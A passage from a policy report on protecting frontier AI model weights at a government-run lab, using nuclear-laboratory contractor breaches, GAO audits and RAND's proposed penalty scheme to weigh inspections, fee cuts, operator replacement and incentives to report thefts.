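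| Who noticed, and how soon | Not stated | Administrators, after about four days | The laboratory, within about a day | Not stated |
| Classified systems reached? | None reported | None reported | No, the system was outside the laboratory | None reported |
| Effect on the operator's fee | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Effect on its contract or orders | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Honeywell still ran the plant in May 2026; new orders not stated |

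The accounts of Oak Ridge and Idaho were written within days or weeks of each intrusion, months before the Energy Department would have rated the operators' performance for the year. Either operator could have lost part of its fee later. For Kansas City, *US Nuclear Security Administration Breached in SharePoint Hack, Linen & Violet Typhoon* (Apostol, 2025) repeats a Bloomberg source's statement that the hackers had not compromised sensitive or classified information at the NNSA.

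More recently, Lyngaas (2026) reported for CNN in July that Russian hackers had spent a year targeting the people named in the article's title, *New warnings that Russian operatives are targeting the emails of US nuclear scientists and defence contractors*, as well as the email servers of nuclear installations. On a vulnerable system, opening an email was enough to let the hackers take three months of the victim's messages and the organisation's whole email directory. Teaching staff not to click on links, an obvious remedy after Oak Ridge, would not have helped. At an AI lab, a stolen directory would also give a spy service a list of people to approach.

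### What GAO found in 2022

*Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, examined whether the NNSA and the seven operators of its eight sites followed six basic practices for managing cyber risks. These included assigning responsibility for the risks and having a strategy to monitor them continuously.

On ordinary computer systems, including those used for weapons design, the NNSA had fully adopted four of the six practices, and the operators had fully adopted three. Both had gaps in their strategies for continuous monitoring, the practice most relevant to covert copying. The NNSA had fully adopted only one practice for the computers inside weapons and none for factory equipment and building controls. Kansas City alone had about 46,000 pieces of such equipment.

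GAO based these findings on documents and interviews. It did not try to break into the sites' systems, so its review shows how well the sites had organised their defences but not whether an attacker would have got through.

GAO's findings on subcontractors are more troubling. The operators' contracts required them to ensure that subcontractors followed the NNSA's cyber rules. All seven operators had copied the rules into their subcontracts, but those at Kansas City, Los Alamos and the Nevada test site told GAO they had no duty to check whether subcontractors followed them. Kansas City's representatives said their budget was tight and went first to protecting the NNSA's own systems. Los Alamos representatives said they lacked the staff and money to check every supplier and gave priority to those with access to classified networks or sensitive information.

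In May 2021 a ransomware attack hit Sol Oriens, a subcontractor to one of the operators. Invoices for NNSA contracts and descriptions of research projects then appeared online, according to media reports that GAO cites. The company said it had no indication that the incident involved classified information.

The NNSA could have used the yearly fee to enforce the operators' duty to monitor their subcontractors' security. A senior official told GAO that the agency would immediately start rating operators on this monitoring, but in January 2022 NNSA staff could not say whether it had done so. Three of the seven operators denied having the duty, although it was already in their contracts, and their ratings gave them little reason to reconsider.

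Progress was slow at first, and by May 2023 the NNSA had not fully carried out any of GAO's nine recommendations, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023). The NNSA estimated that it might have hundreds of thousands of factory and building systems to list. Only the Nevada site had identified the systems behind its most important work, assessed the risks to each and decided how to reduce them. The NNSA also lacked realistic models of how adversaries might attack its weapons.

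In September 2024 the agency replaced its main cyber directive, which dated from 2017 even though agency policy called for a review every three years. By October 2025 GAO had closed all nine recommendations from the 2022 review as implemented.

GAO closed most of the recommendations because the NNSA had issued new directives, plans and guidance. These documents do not show that the sites follow the new rules. One recommendation was that the agency require third-party validation of contractors' and subcontractors' security. A 2022 draft of the directive would have required contractors and subcontractors to obtain an outside certificate within 18 months. In explaining why it closed the recommendation, GAO described a monitoring programme that operators run and federal officials approve, but did not mention an outside assessor.

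In May 2025, nine other GAO recommendations on the Energy Department's computer systems still awaited action by its chief information officer, according to OrangeSlices AI's *Chief Information Officer Open Recommendations*. A year later, GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) listed three priority areas for the Energy Secretary. Weapons cybersecurity was not among them, although the letter named cybersecurity as a government-wide risk that affects the department.

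The SharePoint attacks reached the NNSA about ten months after it issued the new directive. This does not prove that the directive failed, because a flaw without a reliable fix can let attackers into even a well-managed site.

### Why no operator is known to have lost a contract

The closest precedent is Los Alamos, which changed operators in 2006 after a competition that the Energy Department held partly because of earlier computer security failures. The NNSA had a convenient opportunity to change operators at Kansas City after the SharePoint attacks. Honeywell's contract, with every option used, was due to end on 30 September 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *Kansas City National Security Campus*. That was about ten weeks after the attacks began. In May 2026 Honeywell, which has managed the plant for more than seven decades, still listed it among the sites it manages.

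Ten weeks would not have been long enough to find a replacement. The competition for Y-12 and Pantex took 13 months from the request for bids to the first award, and the NNSA had probably decided who would run Kansas City before the attack. Three broader explanations could also account for the lack of dismissals.

One explanation is that the intrusions did too little damage. The attackers took personal data at Idaho and perhaps visitor records at Oak Ridge in 2007, and no public report describes them reaching classified systems. This matters legally as well as politically, because the conditional fee clause and the fines under Part 824 protect classified information, so the theft of 45,047 people's personal details from an operator triggers neither.

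The department acts when classified information is involved, even without a known theft. In August 2025 it reached a settlement with Honeywell because people at Kansas City who lacked the right clearance or a need to know had received classified information, according to the Department of Energy's *Settlement Agreement, Honeywell Federal Manufacturing and Technologies, LLC* (2025). The department did not connect the matter to SharePoint in its announcement.

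In October 2026 the NNSA proposed fining the operator of a Santa Barbara laboratory $196,350 for mishandling classified information. The Santa Barbara Independent's *Santa Barbara Nuclear Lab Cited for Major Security Failure* (2026) reports one violation at the highest severity level, two at the middle level and one at the lowest. The department's usual starting fines for these violations total $392,700. The proposed fine is exactly half that, so the NNSA apparently gave the operator half of the discount available for reporting and correcting violations.

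The damage at Y-12 was also slight, since the protesters took nothing, yet WSI lost its contract there. Officials evidently judged that break-in by what the intruders could have reached. By that standard, an intrusion at the Kansas City plant, which makes most of the parts for nuclear weapons, would be serious even if the hackers took little. Low severity therefore better explains the outcome at Idaho than the one at Kansas City.

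The operators could also put some of the blame on their suppliers. Idaho's records were in a government-approved system, and both the Oak Ridge attack of 2011 and the SharePoint attacks exploited flaws in Microsoft's software. S&P Global reported that a scan of 23,000 SharePoint servers worldwide found more than 400 that attackers had compromised. An operator attacked along with hundreds of other organisations can plausibly say that it was unlucky.

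But each operator had choices of its own. Someone decided to put real records in Idaho's test system. The Energy Department said that its wide use of Microsoft's cloud service limited the damage in 2025, because the flaws affected only SharePoint servers that organisations ran themselves. Whoever kept such a server at Kansas City accepted a risk that much of the department had avoided. Shared fault did not protect WSI from a penalty at Y-12, and it can explain a lighter penalty more easily than no penalty.

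Secrecy could hide some of the consequences for operators. In July 2025 the NNSA admitted that hackers had breached its systems, but the public learned of the Kansas City breach from an anonymous source. Officials have not said what information the Santa Barbara laboratory mishandled or whether anyone saw it without permission. They could also cut an operator's fee after an intrusion and cite only poor management of information technology.

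A change of operator is much harder to hide, because the government normally invites bids and a new company takes over the site. Officials could conceal the reason, but outsiders would still see the change. Secrecy may therefore explain why little is known about fees, but it is a weak explanation for the lack of dismissals.

An operator might also keep an intrusion secret from the government. At Sellafield, a British nuclear site, unnamed insiders alleged that managers had covered up security failings for years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Sellafield Accused of Covering Up Major Cyber Breaches*. One insider said the problems came to light only after workers at another site found they could access Sellafield's servers and told the regulator. Sellafield replied that it took cybersecurity extremely seriously and isolated its critical networks from its office systems. If the allegations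 are true, the regulator could not have punished the failings while it did not know about them.

Four cases are too few to separate these explanations with confidence. A theft of frontier weights would be far more serious than any theft known to have occurred in these intrusions, so the fact that these operators kept their contracts does not mean that an AI lab's operator would. But that operator could still blame its suppliers, and a theft of unclassified weights would fall outside the rules that led to the action against Honeywell and the Santa Barbara operator.

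### What isolation protects, and what it cannot

The hackers entered through email, a document server and a supplier's cloud system, all of which need an outside connection. A classified network like the one that holds OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos has no connection to the internet. An attacker abroad cannot send it a phishing email or probe its servers, and malicious software that gets in another way cannot simply send files back to the attacker.

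Isolation also limits the damage when an office network is breached. Cybersecurity specialists suggested that Kansas City's production machines were probably cut off from its office systems, according to ExecutiveBiz, but they warned against assuming that attackers could never cross the gap. Isolated networks still need new software and data, which staff usually bring in on drives or through controlled transfers, and each delivery could carry malicious code. An employee can also carry files out, as happened with the flash drive at Los Alamos in 2006. Isolation also doesn't protect against a chip that someone tampered with before it arrived.

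Los Alamos can isolate o3 because the people who use it work inside the network. A frontier lab that sells access to its model, or offers it to other agencies, has to receive questions from outside and send back answers. A device that physically allows data to flow only inwards would block those answers.

Suppose each user receives 10,000 tokens a day, about 7,500 words or 40 kilobytes of text. RAND's example of a very strict limit, 400 kilobytes an hour, would be enough for 240 users. A service with a million users would send out 40 gigabytes a day. A thief who increased that traffic by a tenth with hidden stolen data would copy a useful tenth of a one-terabyte weight file in 25 days.

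The lab would also need copies of the model on many machines, perhaps in several data centres, to answer a million people quickly. Each copy would be within reach of computers that communicate with the public. Even at SL5, RAND exempts copies in production use from complete isolation.

A lab could still train its models and store old ones on an isolated network, and move a model to connected machines only when it was ready for release. This would make it much harder for spies to steal a model before its release. After release, they could try to steal the connected copies, which isolating the original would not protect.

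## Combining the instruments in one contract

Suppose researchers at a government AI lab keep a spare copy of the weights on a test server to save time. A security standard makes the copy a violation, inspectors find it, and the government cuts the operator's fee. If the operator deletes the copy but lets staff make another a month later, the government may need to replace the operator. A contract can provide for the standard, inspections, fee cuts and replacement, and each works worse without the others.

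### What fails when one is missing

Without a standard, inspectors could find the copy but couldn't show that the operator had broken a rule. The Energy Department would first have to order the operator to remove the copy, and could fine the operator only for disobeying that order.

Without inspections, the government would have to take the operator's word that no such copy existed. According to Mitch and colleagues, the federal health department at first relied mainly on health care organisations to assess how well they protected patients' records. When it began auditing a sample of them, it found many lacked basic safeguards.

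Without fees and fines, the government has no penalty between complaining to a contractor and dismissing it. In February 2007 the Department of Energy (2007) announced safety violations at Los Alamos from the University of California's time as operator. It issued a notice but no fine, because the law exempted the university from such fines. The fine would have been $1.1 million, at that time the largest in the programme's history. An AI lab's operator with the same exemption could ignore moderate security findings until they became bad enough to threaten its contract.

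If the government can't replace an operator, the most the operator can lose through fee cuts is its fee. A rich parent company might accept that loss if running the lab gave it something more valuable, such as access to the government's computers. Fines also don't help if the operator lacks the skill to fix the problem.

Mitch and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing other industries, where organisations complied less when one element of a regime was weak. They also count the overseer's authority, money and expertise as an element. At Y-12 the government had rules, inspections and penalties, but its on-site security official was not qualified to check a guard test.

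### A cost that does not depend on catching a thief

Suppose inspectors have a 0.6 chance each year of finding a serious shortfall, and the government cuts the fee by $20 million when they do. Tolerating the shortfall then costs the operator an expected

0.6 × $20 million = $12 million a year

even if nobody ever detects a theft. In the earlier deterrence formula, the threat of losing the contract over a covert copy was worth $1.5 million a year, an eighth as much. The second-approval rule costs the operator $9.3 million a year in research, so fear of the inspectors would be enough to make it enforce the rule, while fear of dismissal after a covert theft would not.

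These numbers are invented, so the result is useful only if it still holds when they change. The table shows the expected yearly cost of tolerating the shortfall under less effective inspections and smaller cuts.

| Yearly chance that inspectors find it | $20 million cut | $5 million cut | $2 million cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $12 million | $3 million | $1.2 million |
| 0.3 | $6 million | $1.5 million | $0.6 million |
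| 0.05 | $1 million | $0.25 million | $0.1 million |

The ranking reverses wherever the expected cost of the cut is below $1.5 million. For a $20 million cut, that means a chance of discovery below 7.5 per cent. If the chance of discovery is 60 per cent, it means a cut below $2.5 million. The security-related fee at Y-12 in 2012 was apparently about $2.2 million, just under that second threshold.

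A larger contract does not make the threat of replacement stronger relative to fee cuts, because a larger fee also gives the government more to cut. Suppose the operator has five years left and expects the same fee each year. The threat of losing the contract over a covert copy then amounts to an expected loss of 2.5 per cent of one year's fee. A fee cut with a 0.6 chance of discovery needs to take only 4.2 per cent of a year's fee to match that.

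Replacement works better when the government can see the breach. In the earlier example of a visible intrusion, replacement was also worth $12 million a year, and it would be worth $24 million if the government were certain to dismiss an operator it blamed.

The government can also make replacement more effective by tying it to unrepaired shortfalls instead of thefts. If a shortfall that inspectors find has a 10 per cent chance of eventually costing the operator a $300 million contract, leaving it unrepaired costs an expected $18 million a year on top of the fee cut. This works only if the operator believes the 10 per cent figure, and the record of hacked nuclear laboratories gives it little reason to.

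The fee cut applies only to shortfalls that inspectors can recognise, so it gives the operator no reason to close a route to the weights that is missing from both the rules and the security plan. The threat of replacement does give the operator a reason, but a weak one if the theft would probably stay secret.

### Deadlines at Los Alamos

The Energy Department combined several of these measures after police found classified documents in a former subcontractor employee's home in October 2006. In July 2007 the NNSA proposed fining the University of California $3 million and the new operator, Los Alamos National Security, $300,000. The university's fine was the largest the department had ever assessed, according to Government Technology. The university had stopped running the laboratory under its own contract 13 months earlier, which shows that the department can fine an operator after its contract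 ends. The university settled for $2.8 million in December, according to NNSA (2007).

The Energy Secretary also set the new operator deadlines for security repairs in the Department of Energy's *Compliance Order Requiring Classified Information Security Corrective Measures* (2007). The operator had 30 days to review the laboratory's security problems since 1999 and 60 days to write a plan for fixing them. It had to open a central high-security vault room by the end of September and get fresh approval for every classified computer system by December 2008. People independent of the laboratory had to confirm that the repairs were complete and effective. Each violation could bring a fine of up to $100,000 a day. The operator could appeal within 15 days but had to obey the order during the appeal unless the Secretary said otherwise.

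The department took almost nine months to issue this order. The last deadline fell nearly 26 months after the police found the documents, by which time a five-year contract would have been almost half over.

GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* criticised the planned repairs as short-term and found that the operator's yearly evaluation did too little to reward lasting improvement. Michael Kane, a federal official, wrote in response to GAO's 2009 report on the laboratory's classified network that it was too soon to know whether the order had solved the problem (Route Fifty, *Security lacking for Los Alamos classified network, GAO says*, 2009).

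Six years later, the NNSA proposed fining the same operator $247,500 for losing control of classified matter (Department of Energy, 2015). With a 0.6 chance of discovery, a fine of that size would have an expected cost to an operator of about $150,000, a tenth of the expected cost of the weak threat over a covert copy.

There is better evidence for escalation from pollution control. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) models how industrial plants respond when an environmental regulator watches the worst violators more closely and fines them more heavily. It estimates that without this escalation, pollution damage would rise by 164 per cent if fines stayed constant, and that fines would have to rise by 519 per cent to keep damage constant. Regulators can measure emissions, so the result applies better to violations that can be observed, such as missing approvals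 and open ports, than to undetected thefts.

### From a finding to a new operator

An AI lab's contract could set out the steps in advance, so that officials would not have to design a response after each failure.

| Step | Who decides | Evidence needed | What happens to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Finding | Lead federal inspector | A broken rule and the record or failed test that proves it | Staff remove any exposed copy |
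| 2. Deadline | Federal official who approves the security plan | The cause of the failure and a workable repair | An examiner watches the affected machines |
| 3. Fee cut | Contracting officer | A serious breach, or a failed retest after the deadline | The examiner stays |
| 4. Restriction on handling weights | Head of the inspection office | The fault could still let someone copy the weights | Only a small supervised group may copy or move files |
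| 5. Suspension of training | A senior official outside the sponsoring agency | Training cannot continue without exposing the weights | Engineers save the latest version to isolated storage |
| 6. Show-cause notice | Contracting officer, after legal review | Repeated failure, concealment or inability to make the repair | Federal officials take control of the keys and logs |
| 7. Replacement | Head of the sponsoring agency | No convincing answer to the notice | A caretaker holds the files until a new operator is ready |

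Suppose inspectors find the spare copy on the test server. The operator deletes it but says it needs 30 days to stop staff from making more copies. If the retest fails, the contracting officer cuts the fee and the inspection office restricts who may handle weights. If the next retest fails on day 60, training stops. The show-cause notice follows on day 90, and the operator has 30 days to reply, as B&W Y-12 did. The government could decide on a replacement about four months after the first finding.

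Officials need to be able to skip steps. If an intruder is copying the weights, the head of the inspection office should be able to block all transfers within minutes and determine blame later. Reasonable suspicion should be enough for a temporary block, while a fee cut or fine should require proof that the operator broke a rule. To prevent abuse, the block could expire after 72 hours unless a second official renewed it.

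Restricting access comes before suspending training because a suspension costs the government so much. If the lab spends $10 billion a year, 30 idle days cost about $820 million, less whatever it saves on electricity and supplies. An operator with a 3 per cent fee would lose only about $25 million, even if it earned no fee during that time. The operator might reasonably doubt that the government would suspend training. Restricting access to the weights would slow some engineers, but most researchers could still use the model.

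The final two steps should be more than a larger fine. According to the eCFR, the Energy Department does not intend its fines to put a contractor out of business, and it ends the contract when it wants a contractor to leave. An AI lab's contract could follow the same principle. Fee cuts would press a capable operator to make repairs, and an operator that refused or proved unable to make them would receive a show-cause notice.

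### Looking after the weights between operators

Finding a new operator could take more than a year, as it did for Y-12 and Pantex. An operator that has lost the government's trust should not have unrestricted access to the weights during that time.

The government could name a caretaker for the weights when it first signs the operating contract, perhaps a company that already runs another national laboratory. The caretaker would need to know how to guard encrypted files, but not how to train a frontier model. This would make the threat of replacement more credible, because the government could take the weights away from an operator before finding another company able to do the research.

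On the day of the transfer, the lab would stop training and save every version it needed to isolated storage. Federal officials would check each file's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, against an inventory the government already held. They would then have the working copies erased, encrypt the stored files with new keys and keep those keys. The caretaker would hold the drives, so neither party could read the weights alone.

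The new operator would first have to pass the dummy-file test. It could then receive an old model and, once its monitoring worked, the latest one. These steps would not recover a copy that someone had taken before the transfer.

### RAND's scheme of penalties

RAND's team proposed a similar sequence for private AI developers, which would require Congress to pass a law. The hypothetical regime, SAFE-AI, would give a developer that failed an audit about 30 days to fix critical failures and 90 days to fix moderate ones, with monthly meetings to check progress. Mitch and colleagues give examples of the fines a developer could face if it failed to make the repairs.

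| Violation | Example | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Reporting an incident late | $100,000 to $500,000 |
| Significant | Repeatedly failing to install core protections | $500,000 to $10 million |
| Critical | Wilful neglect of security | From $10 million, plus perhaps $5 million a day |

A critical violation that continued for 30 days after the first fine would cost $160 million. The Energy Department's highest fine for a single violation over 30 days is about $5.6 million.

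The team would cap total fines at a share of the developer's yearly revenue, such as 2 per cent. A company with revenue of $40 billion would have a cap of $800 million. But a consortium often creates a new company to run a government laboratory, and that company may earn little besides its fee. B&W Y-12 could have earned a fee of $60.9 million in 2012, and 2 per cent of that is only $1.2 million. The cap for a government AI lab would therefore need to depend on the parent companies' revenue. This has some precedent, because the Energy Department considers a contractor's parent companies when the contractor claims that it can't afford a fine.

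SAFE-AI would also let the regulator halt the training of a frontier model and publish the names of developers that broke the rules. The regulator could not put another company in charge, because the developer owns the lab. The government could replace the contractor at a lab it owns, which gives it a more severe remedy. But government ownership also creates a conflict of interest, because the government would decide whether to suspend training of a model it wants. Under SAFE-AI, a five-member board confirmed by the Senate would oversee major enforcement decisions. A similar board could decide when to suspend training at a government lab.

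### Making security a condition of federal contracts

The government could go further and withhold all its contracts, not only the contract to run the lab, from a company that failed a review. In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged President Trump to require developers to pass a review before holding federal contracts. The proposal would apply to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI.

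The proposed review, which CNA described as screening models for security threats, would test what a model can do, such as help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon. It would not check how developers protect their weights, so a company could pass with a harmless model whose weights were on every employee's laptop. The president's order three weeks later made the government's reviews of new models voluntary.

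The government could attach the same penalty to a test of weight security. A company that wanted to run the government's lab, or sell the government anything else, would have to show that a red team couldn't steal the company's commercial weights. That would put more money at stake than a single operating contract does. It would also make companies protect the copies on their own servers, which a lab's contract might not cover.

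However, the government may need the companies it would exclude. If three companies could run the lab and each had a 60 per cent chance of passing, there would be a 35 per cent chance that fewer than two passed. In that case, the government would have no competition for the contract, and officials would be tempted to lower the standard or waive it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation also proposed that officials whose agency is in a contract dispute with a company should not review that company's models. At a government lab, this would keep the officials who negotiate the operator's fee out of decisions about its security findings.

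### The case for relying mainly on replacement

An operator's engineers know their systems better than any inspector does, including which old server nobody monitors and which colleague shares a password. Detailed rules direct their attention to whatever the government has listed, even if they could quickly find a more dangerous weakness. Mitch and colleagues warn that officials may lack the expertise to keep AI security rules up to date, and that companies with no say in the rules may do only the minimum.

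An operator that expected to lose its contract after any theft, however it happened, would have a reason to look for weaknesses itself. It could replace the $9.3 million approval rule with a $2 million measure that worked as well, without waiting for an official to agree. If attackers changed their methods, it could respond the same day, whereas a new federal rule can take years.

A credible rival for the contract would add to the pressure on the current operator, because it would look for the operator's mistakes and tell the government about them. Competition would also force the operator to keep its research good and its costs low, which no security fee can do. The government would need fewer inspectors, but it would have to be willing to dismiss an operator.

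This could work if the government learned of most failures before the contract ended, could usually tell who was at fault, had a qualified company ready to take over, and could stop the failed operator's owners from returning in another team. With a $300 million contract, the chances of detection, blame and termination would have to multiply to at least 0.31 to make the operator enforce the approval rule, or about 68 per cent each if all three are equal. In the covert-copy example, they multiply to only 0.05.

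Those conditions could plausibly hold for armed break-ins, sabotage and theft by people who post the weights online. They are unlikely to hold for theft by a spy service that keeps the weights to itself, the threat a government lab would most need to worry about. A rival company would not know about such a theft either.

Past contractor replacements also suggest that the gains are modest. GAO found that Triad, which took over Los Alamos in 2018, had improved its policies for reporting safety problems, but that several later incidents and injuries showed it had not fully learned from past mistakes. Safety is easier to observe than whether a computer file has stayed secret, so a new AI lab operator might improve more slowly.

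Replacing the operator therefore works better as the last step in dealing with covert theft than as the main protection. There is still good reason to leave the operator some freedom. The contract could let it propose cheaper measures and adopt them quickly once they pass a federal test, while inspectors continue to check the most important rules.

### Penalties that reward silence

Suppose an operator discovers that someone has copied the weights. If it tells the government, it has a 50 per cent chance of losing its $300 million contract, an expected loss of $150 million. If it says nothing, the government has a 20 per cent chance of finding out and would then certainly end the contract. The expected loss from saying nothing is therefore $60 million, so an operator that cared only about money would keep quiet.

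In this example, the operator expects to lose less by reporting only if the chance of dismissal after a prompt report is lower than the chance that a cover-up comes to light. Harsher punishment for the theft itself gives the operator more reason to stay silent. The contract should instead punish concealing a failure more heavily than the failure itself.

RAND's example fines do not clearly give developers a reason to report failures promptly. SAFE-AI would require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, but it treats late reporting as a moderate violation. A developer that found a critical failure might face a $10 million fine if it reported it promptly, and reporting late might add no more than $500,000. The daily fines would make a long delay expensive, but only if the regulator eventually learned of the failure.

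The Energy Department's discounts for prompt reporting and repair offer more protection. According to the eCFR, a violation normally doesn't qualify for a complete waiver if it was wilful or if earlier repairs should have prevented it. The department generally gives no credit for self-identification if an event, such as a missing document, exposes a problem that the contractor should already have found, which gives contractors a reason to look for problems early.

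Waiving the fine is not enough to encourage the operator to report a theft if it still expects to be dismissed. The contract could promise that a promptly reported theft would never by itself be grounds for a show-cause notice. The operator would still be liable for wilful or repeated neglect that made the theft possible. Otherwise, it could leave the weights unprotected and avoid all blame by reporting the theft.

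After a report, the government would still need to restrict access or suspend training to stop further copying. If the operator lost $25 million in fees during a 30-day suspension, it would have another reason not to report. The contract could therefore require the government to keep paying the fee when the suspension followed a prompt report, and to withhold it when inspectors had found the problem.

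Employees can make a cover-up riskier. If ten people know about a hidden theft and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 40 per cent. Together with the government's own 20 per cent chance of discovering the theft, that raises the total to 52 per cent. The contractor would then expect to lose slightly less by reporting the theft than by hiding it, even without special protection for reporting. SAFE-AI would let employees report violations confidentially to the regulator and forbid retaliation. At a lab with classified weights, employees would need a way to reach an official with the right clearance without going through their managers.

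Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants developers to report security incidents whether or not they have released the model, partly so that the government learns of near misses. At a government lab, for example, a limit on outgoing data might stop an attempt to copy the weights. The operator could report the attempt without admitting a loss, and inspectors would learn which route the attacker had tried. Inspectors would probably hear of fewer such attempts if officials counted each one against the operator in its yearly rating.
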